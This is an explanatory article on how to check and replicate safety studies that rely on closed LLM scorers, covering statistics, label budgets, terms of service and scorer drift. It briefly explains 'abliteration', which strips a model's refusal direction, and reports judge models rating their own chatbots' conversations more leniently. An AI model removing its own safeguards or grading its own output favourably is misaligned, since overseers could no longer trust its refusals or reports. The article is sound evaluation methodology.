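Aymara's scorer is probably far better than the scoring in Fiedler's biology test. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.85 in the Aymara human check, compared with 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma in Fiedler's test, so a shared correction would magnify any mismatch much less. Judging exam reasoning is also a different task from applying a safety policy. But the top six models are so close that a small mismatch would be enough to change their order. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim when they differ between models or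 when the scorer is poor.

Some studies test their rankings by adding random errors to the labels. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on how often its judge had disagreed with humans. The rankings barely moved, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. This check is useful, but random errors affect all models alike and tend to average out. As the study acknowledges, the check doesn't rule out systematic bias, which would favour one model over another.

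### The models differ more clearly than the paper reports

Contreras found a barely significant difference among the 20 models overall, and no significant difference between any particular pair. His existing data already show the differences that he suggests a larger set of tests would reveal. He missed them because of the statistical test he used.

The test is an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them and reports the ratio as F. Chance alone would produce an F near 1. The result was F(19, 180) = 1.68 for the models and F(9, 190) = 37.37 for the policies. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups and scores.

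The test for models is flawed because it treats all the variation among a model's ten scores, one for each policy, as noise. Most of that variation is systematic. Nearly every model does well on misinformation and badly on privacy, because the scorer fails far more replies under the privacy policy. A better test adjusts for the difficulty of each policy before comparing models.

The two published results are enough to calculate it. An F value can be turned back into a share of the total variation:

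$$\text{share} = \frac{df_1 \times F}{df_1 \times F + df_2}.$$

For models, this is 31.92 / 211.92 = 0.1506. For policies, it is 336.33 / 526.33 = 0.6390. Every model has exactly one score on every policy, so the two shares don't overlap, and what remains is 1 − 0.1506 − 0.6390 = 0.2104. The 200 scores have 199 degrees of freedom. Taking away 19 for the models and 9 for the policies leaves 171. The new test for models is therefore

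$$F(19, 171) = \frac{0.1506 / 19}{0.2104 / 171} \approx 6.4.$$

If the models' scores did not differ consistently, an F this large would occur less than once in a million studies. The published test gave a probability of about one in 25.

From the published standard deviation of all 200 scores (26.0 points), a reader can calculate that the original pairwise test required a gap of about 41 points for significance. The largest gap in the study is 34 points, so the test could not have found a significant difference between any pair of models. Accounting for policy difficulty also lowers the required gap to about 21 points. Claude Haiku 3.5, at 86.2%, is then clearly separate from Command R, at 52.4%, and from the other models below about 65%, but the top six models remain indistinguishable from one another.

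These figures are approximate. Analysis of variance assumes a similar spread of scores in every group, but here the standard deviation ranges from 6.7 points on misinformation to 24.9 on sexually explicit content. An F of 6.4 is easily large enough to allow for this difference. To avoid the approximation, a reader can copy the 200 scores from the study's heatmap and run the test on them directly.

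None of this makes the labels more likely to be right. A large F means the scorer's labels differ consistently between models, for whatever reason. Suppose a scorer flagged every reply longer than 200 words, regardless of safety. Some models consistently write longer replies than others, so their scores would also differ consistently, and F could be very large. The false biology gap in Fiedler's study was also statistically convincing. The better test makes it much harder to dismiss the Aymara ranking as noise, but it can't distinguish a difference in safety from a consistent error by the scorer.

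### Which replies were unsafe?

Apart from the human check, every published score and test depends only on how many of a model's replies passed under each policy, so a reader can't use them to work out which replies the scorer failed. For example, if the scorer had failed the 12 harmless replies among a model's 22 privacy replies and passed the ten harmful ones, the averages, rankings and F values would be the same as if it had failed any other 12.

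The only evidence on that point is the human check, and readers have only its totals. The scorer and the rater disagreed on 16 replies, but readers can't tell whether these were all borderline cases or included, for example, a detailed answer about self-harm that the scorer passed. Nor can they tell whether all 16 concerned one policy. The 210 agreements are no easier to assess, because the rater and the scorer could have misread a policy in the same way, and kappa would count those shared errors as agreement.

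The 20 replies printed in full are only illustrations, so a reader who agreed with all of their labels still couldn't work out the error rate for the other 4,500.

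## What can a researcher test by sending texts to the scorer?

A researcher with an account on the scoring service can send it texts and see which ones it marks as failing. This provides labels for individual replies, which Contreras mostly left out, and doesn't require access to the scorer's weights or instructions. How much the researcher can learn about the original study from these labels depends on which texts they have.

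### Three ways to repeat the study

A researcher can rescore the study's saved replies with the same scorer. The texts are fixed, so if a label changes, the scorer must be the cause. Either it is inconsistent from one call to the next, or the company has changed it since the study.

Rescoring the saved replies with a different scorer shows how much the choice of scorer affects the results. If the new scorer passes 80% of the replies and the original passed 73%, the difference comes from the scorers, because both scored the same replies.

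A researcher can also write new prompts from the published policies, collect new replies and score them. This tests a broader claim, such as that chatbots handle privacy badly, and it can show whether the finding depended on the original prompts. But a different result is hard to explain, because the prompts, the replies and often the target models have all changed.

If a study withholds its prompts and replies, a researcher can carry out only the design with new prompts in full. A researcher could rescore the 20 printed replies from the Aymara study, but that is a small sample. If none of $n$ labels changes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate of change is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 14% for 20 replies. This bound assumes a random sample, but several of the printed replies are easy cases, such as a one-line refusal to explain how to train dogs for fighting.

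Contreras published the inputs he used to generate his prompts: the software call, the description of the target models that he gave Aymara, the ten policies, the example prompts for three of them, and his extra instructions for the policy on sexual content. Anyone with a working account could use the same inputs to generate a new set of 25 prompts per policy.

The results would differ somewhat by chance. Suppose a model's true pass rate on a policy is 50%, and both studies use 22 prompts. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

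$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{22}} = 0.15,$$

so the scores would differ by more than 15 points about a third of the time, even if nothing had changed. A replicator should therefore compare averages over many models or policies rather than single cells of the table.

A researcher could also give the 24 discarded prompts to current models and score each reply several times. The scorer was inconsistent on exactly these prompts in the automated check, so any remaining inconsistency is most likely to appear there.

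### Scoring the same text repeatedly

The simplest test of a scorer is to send it the same text more than once. A researcher might take 200 replies, including plenty of borderline ones, send each of them five times in random order, and count how many get more than one label. Aymara's scorer also returns a confidence score with each label, which is worth saving because it can change even when the label doesn't. A service may store its earlier answers and return them, which would make the scorer look perfectly consistent. Adding a space to the end of the text may prevent this.

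Rewording the scorer's instructions is a harder test. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had an LLM judge rate conversations with chatbots, then repeated the ratings with two paraphrases of the rubric. The scores hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.96 out of 1. Outsiders can't reword a closed scorer's internal instructions, but Aymara's customers can reword the policy, which they write themselves.

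Rescoring a text is different from rerunning a whole evaluation. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) mostly reran whole evaluations. They built SimpleAudit, an open-source tool for comparing models in languages or sectors that have no labelled safety benchmark. One model, the auditor, plays a user and questions the target model over several turns. A judge then grades the conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4, and SimpleAudit converts the average grade to a scale from 0 to 100.

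Gautam and colleagues ran each audit ten times and measured the typical gap between the score from fewer runs and the ten-run average. For ordinary, safety-trained models, the gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. They conclude that ten runs make a score stable to within roughly one point.

The 0.9 makes the nine-run average look more accurate than it is, because the nine runs are among the ten in the average it is compared with. Leaving out one run of ten moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by nine is 0.92, so any data would have shown the same ninefold fall. With nine fresh runs, the error would fall by a factor of about three, to nearly 3 points.

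Those figures are for single scenarios, and a score averaged over many scenarios varies less. In a later comparison of two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, Gautam and colleagues report that whole-audit scores for two of the Borealis models had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points between runs. A ten-run average then has a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is small enough to trust the 14-point gap between the families' 4-billion-parameter models, but not the 0.8-point gap between their smallest models.

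None of these figures isolates the scorer's consistency, because every rerun produces a new conversation. Gautam and colleagues measured it by having GPT-5 grade the same transcripts again. About 4% of the conversations it first graded as serious failures received a grade of minor problem or pass the second time.

### Replies with a known difference

A scorer that passes every text is perfectly consistent, so a researcher also needs texts that it should score differently. Gautam and colleagues got such texts from "abliterated" models. A developer makes an abliterated model by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that leads it to refuse requests, then removing that direction. The modified model has much the same abilities as the original but rarely refuses.

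The researchers ran eight Norwegian scenarios on ordinary and abliterated versions of three Qwen3.5 models, ten times each, and compared the scores using AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ten runs of each version make 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means the ordinary model scored higher in 98 of them. Across the judges and auditors that the researchers considered reliable, the values ranged from 0.89 to 1.00.

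A researcher can run the same test on a closed scorer by giving identical prompts to an open model and its abliterated copy, then sending both sets of replies to the service. A scorer that fails this test is useless, but passing shows little, since a program that only searched for refusals would probably pass too. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison covers only the safety that comes from training a model to refuse.

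Pairs of replies that differ in one sentence are more informative. For example, a researcher could delete the advice to ask a pharmacist from the reply about warfarin and ibuprofen, and score both versions under the policy on professional advice. If both fail, the scorer probably doesn't count that advice as a disclaimer. The same method could explain why the scorer passed Llama 4 Scout and failed Claude Haiku 3.5 for similar tips about the court case. Contreras printed both replies, so a researcher could add "I'm not a lawyer" to Claude's and see whether the label changes. A few dozen such pairs for each policy would show quite a lot about how the scorer applies it.

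The difficulty of the questions also affects the result. With one judge, using a stronger auditor cut the AUROC for the smallest Qwen model from 0.97 to 0.89, because tougher questioning lowered the ordinary model's scores towards those of the abliterated one. Gautam and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each component explained after allowing for the other two: 0.52 for the target model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The model asking the questions therefore mattered about as much as the one grading the answers. Someone who replicates the Aymara study with harder prompts should expect lower scores even if the models and the scorer are unchanged.

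### Inputs that should make no difference

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses "dark current" to mean a judge's preference for one of two identical answers. The term comes from light sensors, which produce a small current even in total darkness. The judges were given 102 pairs of identical answers, so the only correct verdict was a tie. Two Qwen models, each tested with neutral and strict instructions, never picked a winner. With no errors in 102 trials, the true error rate is probably below 2.9%.

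But a judge that calls every pair a tie would also get a perfect result. Usami and colleagues therefore gave the judges the same 102 tasks with one answer that the benchmark labeled better and one that it labeled worse. Under neutral instructions, the two models chose the better answer 82% and 87% of the time. Under strict instructions, this fell to 59% and 79%, which missed the standard the team had set in advance. One of the models had started calling about a third of these pairs ties.

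A judge can also fail the test on identical pairs yet usually choose the better answer. Under neutral instructions, the open model gpt-oss-120b picked a winner in two of the 102 identical pairs, so its error rate could be as high as 6%, above the team's limit of 5%. But it chose the better answer 89% of the time, which makes it preferable to a judge that never errs on identical pairs but misses 41% of the better answers.

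Blank texts need a separate test. Llama 3.1 8B correctly declared a tie in all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs where both answers were empty or only spaces. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 67%, which is wrong for both kinds of text. Safety studies have to handle blank replies. Contreras counted 85 refusals to respond as safe, and one of the safe replies he printed is only a notice that a content filter had blocked the text. If the scorer marks blank replies as unsafe, a replicator who sends them to it instead of counting them as safe could get an average up to about 1.7 points lower.

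Most safety scorers read one reply at a time, so they can't choose between identical answers. The equivalent test is to change something the policy doesn't cover and check that the label stays the same. A researcher could turn bullet points into paragraphs, or rewrite one model's safe replies in another model's style. If the label changes, the scorer's reaction to style may be distorting the ranking. Someone has to confirm that the rewriting didn't change the meaning. Usami and colleagues excluded pairs of differently worded answers from their main study because nobody had independently checked that the answers were equivalent.

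A scorer can also do well overall but badly on one type of task. In a larger test with 485 tasks, another Qwen model made no errors on identical pairs. Under strict instructions, it chose the better answer 80% of the time overall, but only 38% of the time on tasks that required following precise instructions. A researcher testing Aymara's scorer should therefore report results for each of the ten policies.

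### Three figures from a mental-health audit

The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues shows how different a scorer can look under different tests. A language model played users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. LLM judges rated the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental-health risk or quality. The team checked the judges in four ways. One check compared scores across three separate simulations of the same user and chatbot. The scores were fairly stable, with an agreement of 0.75 out of 1 between single runs. The table shows the other three checks.

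| Result | Texts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.91 | 810 whole conversations | Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 |
| AUC = 0.98 | Single replies that Grok 4 wrote to order as low or high risk | Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings with the risk level that Grok had to produce |
| r = 0.49 | 375 single exchanges | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 27 clinicians |

The correlation of 0.91 means that two language models, using the same rubric, ranked the conversations in nearly the same order. If both make the same errors about mental illness, the correlation will still be high.

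AUC is another name for AUROC, so 0.98 means that the judge almost always rated the high-risk reply higher. But the team got these replies by giving Grok 4 the rubric's description of each risk and asking for a reply that would score 1 or 10. Recognising extreme texts written to fit the judge's own rubric is much easier than rating an ordinary reply that is slightly too reassuring.

The clinicians rated exchanges from the actual conversations without seeing the judge's scores or the chatbots' names. The team chose exchanges from every level of the judge's scale, so many were from the middle, where rating is difficult. The clinicians also disagreed, and the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same exchanges was only 0.41.

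That disagreement limits how closely any scorer can match a single clinician. If each rating is the clinicians' shared opinion plus independent noise, a scorer that matched the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with a single clinician at $\sqrt{0.41} = 0.64$. The observed 0.49 is 77% of that maximum, so the judge's ratings seem to match the shared opinion fairly well, though far from perfectly. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician, which is a modest standard when clinicians agree so little. The clinicians were all medical doctors, but none of the ten who stated a specialty was a psychiatrist.

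All three figures in the table measure the order of the ratings rather than their level. A judge that rated every exchange two points too high could get the same results. For the comparison with clinicians, the team first subtracted each clinician's average rating to remove differences in strictness. The percentage of safe replies in a study depends on the scorer's cutoff between safe and unsafe, so a researcher who reports that percentage needs to know the scorer's sensitivity and specificity.

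The audit also found that models rate their own conversations more leniently. In an extra test, four of the chatbots served as judges, and they rated their own conversations 0.9 points less concerning, on average, than the other three judges did. Weilnhammer and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by using judges that weren't among the chatbots. Readers of the Aymara study can't tell whether its proprietary scorer is a version of one of the 20 models it ranked.

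### How many human labels are enough?

To measure sensitivity and specificity, a researcher draws replies at random from each target model, hides the scorer's labels and the models' names, and asks people to apply the written policy. At least two people should label some of the same replies to show how often they disagree. The number of labels needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be.

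The specificity in the Aymara human check was about 0.94. To estimate a specificity near that value to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, the researcher needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.94 \times 0.06}{0.05^2} \approx 87$$

truly safe replies. This is the number for each target model, because the scorer may make more false alarms on some models than on others. Nobody knows in advance which replies are safe, so the researcher has to label more than 87. If about three-quarters are safe, the total is around 115 per model, or 2,300 for all 20 models. Contreras had 226.

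Sensitivity is harder to measure for the safest models. At a sensitivity of 0.91, the same precision requires about 126 truly unsafe replies per model. The scorer flagged only about 31 of Claude Haiku 3.5's 226 replies, so labelling all 226 wouldn't be enough. At that rate, the researcher would need roughly 900 prompts.

A funded team could afford these labels, though the cost isn't trivial. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid clinicians $65 for a session that typically covered 16 exchanges, or about $4 per rating. At that price, one label for each of 2,300 replies would cost about $9,500. Most of the ten policies don't need a doctor to apply them, so other raters might well charge less.

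Scoring adds relatively little computation. In SimpleAudit, the judge used 18% of the 422,000 tokens (word fragments) in an average run. This share doesn't show what a commercial service charges for its scores.

### Terms of service and legal protection

A researcher also needs permission to run these tests. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which apply to customers who use Claude as a judge through its commercial service, prohibit attempts to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" or to use them to build a competing product. Gray Swan, which sells AI safety services, also prohibits reverse engineering in its *Terms of Service*, and any use "beyond the scope of the access granted in this Agreement".

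Scoring the same text five times is probably ordinary use under such terms. A company could more plausibly object if a researcher sent hundreds of paired replies to work out its hidden rubric. Training a free substitute on the scorer's labels would be riskier still, although other researchers would want one if the service closed.

A scorer's terms of service could prohibit researchers from comparing it with its rivals. Fireworks AI, which hosts models rather than selling safety scores, prohibits competitive benchmarking in its terms, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies.

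Developers of the target models also set terms of use. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibit abuse of their platforms, which often includes getting round safety guardrails. A replicator who writes prompts to draw out unsafe replies might therefore break a developer's rules before sending anything to the scorer. Davidson and colleagues also note that companies change their terms at irregular intervals, so a project that complies at the start may no longer comply by the end. Publication can also be a problem because some social media platforms no longer let researchers share data for peer review.

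Companies can enforce these rules by closing accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. It proposes a "safe harbor", a commitment by companies to protect people who test their systems in good faith. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, suggest that companies promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke their published rules for testing. They also want a central body to pass reports of flaws to every affected company. Davidson and colleagues propose adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms, modelled on academic licences for software and data. It would explicitly permit research on sensitive topics with ethical oversight.

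These proposals mainly cover companies that develop AI models. A business that sells only safety scores would have to make the same promises separately, and a promise not to sue still wouldn't oblige it to give a critic an account.

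## What happens when the scorer changes or is shut down?

An account with a company helps a replicator only while the company still runs the scorer that the study used. The company can retrain the scorer and keep its name (a silent change), release a new version under a new name (an announced replacement), or stop offering the scorer (a withdrawal). After a silent change, outsiders get different labels without knowing why. Google's Perspective API changed silently for years and closes on 31 December 2026. With LLM judges, replicators mostly face announced replacements, because providers release new versions every few months.

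### How Perspective became the standard

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia. Users send in a short text and get back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective also scores severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks, but most researchers kept only the toxicity score and called a text toxic if it passed a threshold, often 0.5.

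*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 compare it with other classifiers, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 use it to study online discussion, and 29 use it to filter training data. The other 18 are critiques.

Perspective became popular because it was free, returned scores in a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and was backed by Google. It launched in the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, when publishers and platforms badly needed automated moderation. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Once the main benchmarks had adopted it, anyone who wanted to compare a new model with published results had to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it became the standard largely for this reason, rather than because anyone had shown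 it to be the most valid tool.

The scores were easy to misread. A toxicity score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as bad as one scoring 0.4. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of comments. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of each text, which the published documentation didn't mention, so a long chatbot reply that turned abusive in its third paragraph could have scored as harmless.

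### The same texts with different labels

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded insults change, but it gave users no version number to cite. It ran a mailing group for announcements, where it warned that scores might change without notice.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of changes to the scorer by rescoring old texts. The first were from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. The dataset's creators had used Perspective to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. In the usual test, a language model continues the prompt and Perspective scores the model's continuation.

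The published scores dated from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences in February 2023, about 5,000 fell in the top quarter of the scale, down from 25,000, and nearly 49,000 fell in the bottom quarter. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a 49% drop, but the counts work out to 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

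They then rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of a model's continuations that Perspective labels toxic. That share changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because a model's rank also depends on other models' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd after its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. The least toxic models barely moved, but the benchmark had been running for only about six months.

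Rescoring only part of the data can also skew results. Most studies scored new continuations but kept the 2020 labels for sorting prompts into toxic and non-toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the newer version of Perspective kept the toxic label for only the more toxic half of the prompts labeled toxic in 2020, and more toxic prompts lead to more toxic continuations.

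Copying scores from older papers is probably worse. The UDDIA paper, which introduced a method for making language models less toxic, took the scores of competing methods from an earlier paper. Later releases of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, so a new method could beat one scored earlier without being any better. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's outputs, the method was only a few months old, yet its "expected maximum toxicity" (the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that would explain such a fall. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to its competitors than it had in the published results.

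These comparisons show that the scorer changed, but not which release was closer to human judgement. Perspective may well have improved between 2020 and 2023, but even an improvement makes old and new scores incomparable.

### One tool as labeller, filter and grader

Researchers also used Perspective to build the systems it later scored. Google and DeepMind reported using it to remove toxic text from training data. Other researchers trained models on Perspective's labels, then evaluated those models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. DExperts, a method for steering language models away from toxic text, used Perspective for both training labels and evaluation.

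Using the same scorer to filter training data and grade the resulting model hides the scorer's mistakes. In early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Suppose a developer filters a training set with a scorer that makes this mistake. The filter removes many harmless pages by and about gay people, and the resulting model rarely writes sentences like that one. If the same scorer then grades the model, it gives a lower toxicity score even though the model has become worse at discussing gay people.

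Someone who graded the model with an independent scorer or human raters might notice. Hartmann and colleagues describe the loop from published accounts of how researchers used the tool, and haven't measured how much damage it did. But the logic is sound and applies to any closed scorer whose labels developers train on.

Outsiders found other biases by sending texts to Perspective and comparing the scores. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that Perspective rated German as more toxic than other languages. A moderator relying on it would remove four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Nobody outside Jigsaw can say whether the cause was the German training data, the people who labelled it or the instructions they received, because Jigsaw didn't document the labelling process well enough.

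Jigsaw published model cards and papers on Perspective's architecture, training data and bias tests, including the failure on "I am a gay man", and then ran a public competition to reduce that bias. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is one reason Perspective's failures are so well documented, and that its closed competitors may be no better. The documented failures therefore don't show that Perspective was unusually bad, since a scorer with no published criticism may be one that nobody has been able to study.

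### New versions of LLM judges

Users of LLM judges can usually see when a model has a new name, but they often assume the new version applies the same standard, perhaps a little more accurately.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared older and newer models from the same company as reviewers of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, before the conference had decided which to accept. Each model received the official review form and rated papers from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 count as accepting. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. In both comparisons, the newer model accepted only papers that the older one had also accepted.

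Rerun noise can't explain this. When Guo ran the same versions twice on about two dozen papers, between one and five papers crossed the acceptance threshold. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't help either. Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%, and Opus 4.6's acceptance rate rose to 92%.

The rankings changed much less. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' estimates of where each paper stood among all submissions had a correlation of 0.73, even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or more. Setting a separate cutoff for each version, so that each accepts its own top 30%, raises their agreement from 32 to about 46 of 56 papers, but this doesn't show that either version is right.

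Part of the change was in the criticisms. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had each version rate the other's written critiques. Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones cut the acceptance rate by 35 points on average, and by the same amount when a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the rating. Once Guo had rewritten all the critiques in neutral wording, those from Opus 5.5 contained a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those from Opus 4.6 contained 12. GPT-6.1 Sol judged most of the weaknesses to be real, finding support in the paper for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's.

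Reviewing papers is a different task from judging whether a reply about warfarin is safe, and safety labels may be more stable. But pass rates in both tasks are vulnerable when many scores fall near the cutoff. In Guo's main sample, the models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so nearly every paper was next to the cutoff between reject and accept. A safety study with deliberately borderline prompts, like the Aymara study, could also have many replies near its cutoff.

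### Newer judges aren't always harsher

Scoring became harsher in both of Guo's main comparisons, but version changes don't always have that effect. Zhang and Yang (2026) compared neighbouring versions of three open models used to score research proposals in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was on average only slightly stricter than Gemma 3, and the difference could have been due to chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

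They describe a judge's score for a text $x$ as

$$s(x) = g(w \cdot z(x) + b).$$

Here $z(x)$ is the judge's assessment of the text on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and $w$ is the weight of each criterion. The offset $b$ sets how lenient or strict the judge is overall, and $g$ converts the result to a score on the scale. A new version can change any of these, and the remedy depends on which ones changed.

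- If only $b$ changes, all scores move up or down together and the order stays the same. Users can correct the new scores with a sample of texts that both versions have scored.
- If $w$ changes, some texts swap places. No correction based on the old score alone can fix this, because two texts with the same old score may now deserve different new ones. Users have to rescore everything or keep the old version.
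- If $g$ becomes nearly flat, good and bad texts get the same score, and users shouldn't adopt the new version for that task.

An average score can stay about the same even when a scorer becomes stricter on some items and more lenient on others. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals that human reviewers considered weak and more lenient on strong ones, so the two differences largely cancelled. Similarly, an updated safety scorer could fail more replies about self-harm and fewer about copyright while the overall safety score stays at 87%.

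Version 3.2 of Mistral still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed ones, but it gave nearly every proposal the same score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem didn't appear when the model reviewed code. Zhang and Yang also report that 59% of the top-rated 30% changed between the two Mistral versions. The upgrade was less harmful than that figure suggests, because the older version was already not very reliable and only about 14 percentage points of the turnover went beyond what rerunning a single version produced.

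Before switching judges, Zhang and Yang recommend a test of about 200 calls on texts from the user's own field. The user first checks whether more than half of the scores are identical or whether clearly good and bad texts get similar scores, and then whether the order of the texts changed more than it does between two runs of one version. If none of these problems appears but more than 10% of texts crossed the pass mark, the user can adjust the scores. Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the test needs more trials. Their results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 met the conditions for adjustment, which cut disagreements at the pass mark from 33% to 19% on a larger set of proposals.

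All of Zhang and Yang's judges except two extra pairs are open, so open models change between versions too. But anyone who saved Qwen 3.5's weights can keep running it after Qwen 3.6 comes out.

### Essays as a test of the scorer

The essay-grading audit *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same 977 Portuguese essays. In every pair, the average scores differed by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its scores would fall sharply even if its students wrote just as well.

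Before data collection, the audit predicted "silent drift", in which a new version would become stricter or more lenient while its agreement with human graders stayed the same. The data refuted this, because agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and someone tracking it could have noticed. The prediction concerned changes between named versions, so this result does not show whether a provider alters a model without renaming it.

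To check whether the judges changed during the study, the audit had every judge score the same 12 essays up to three times. This check found no unannounced changes, but it did detect the withdrawal of Claude Sonnet 4, which refused all 12 essays. A small or brief change could easily go unnoticed with so few essays and scoring times, so this is only modest evidence that the judges stayed the same.

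More essays make the check more sensitive. When two versions score the same essay, the difference between their scores varies from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair. Taking the lowest figure, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\frac{47}{\sqrt{20}} = 10.5 \quad \text{with 20 essays, and} \quad \frac{47}{\sqrt{100}} = 4.7 \quad \text{with 100.}$$

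The smallest change in the audit, 19 points, is less than two standard errors with 20 essays but about four with 100. In the audit's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect the other four changes at least 86% of the time.

The direction of changes in safe-or-unsafe labels can help distinguish a change in the scorer from rerun noise, which tends to flip labels both ways. If eight labels change on a fixed set of replies and all go from safe to unsafe, the probability that evenly balanced noise would produce such a one-sided result, in either direction, is $2 \times 0.5^8$, or less than 1%.

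### Did the target model change, or the scorer?

Suppose a chatbot had a safety score of 87% in 2025 and has 80% in 2027. The company that makes the chatbot may have made it less safe, or the scorer may have become stricter. A researcher who has the 2025 replies can send them to the current scorer. If they now get 83%, the scorer accounts for four points of the fall, because those replies haven't changed. The other three points come from the new replies. (This split is approximate, since a new scorer may treat the new chatbot's style differently from the old one's.)

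Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the organisers of benchmarks such as HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the organisers would rescore every earlier model too.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for companies that monitor a product continuously. The company keeps a set of texts with human scores, called anchors, and mixes them with the product's new outputs for the judge to score. A worse product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores for them move away from the human scores, the judge has changed.

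It is hard to tell when a shift in scores is too large to be chance. A common approach is to run a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate each time a new score arrives. Over hundreds of tests, the false alarms add up. In Li's simulations, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li replaces it with a running bet against the judge's stability. Let $g_i$ be the gap between the judge's score and the human score on the $i$th anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $q_0$ be the average gap at the start. To detect a harsher judge, the monitor multiplies its evidence at each step:

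$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i (q_0 - g_i)\bigr).$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so $W_n$ has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks it. If the judge's scores fall by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap falls by 0.1. With a bet of 1, $W_n$ grows by about 10% per anchor and passes 100 after about 49 anchors. Li ran one such bet for each direction and each of five scoring criteria, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 10%.

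A separate monitor tracks the product's scores. Li blames the judge if the anchors trigger an alarm before that monitor does or soon after, and blames the product if only the monitor triggers one.

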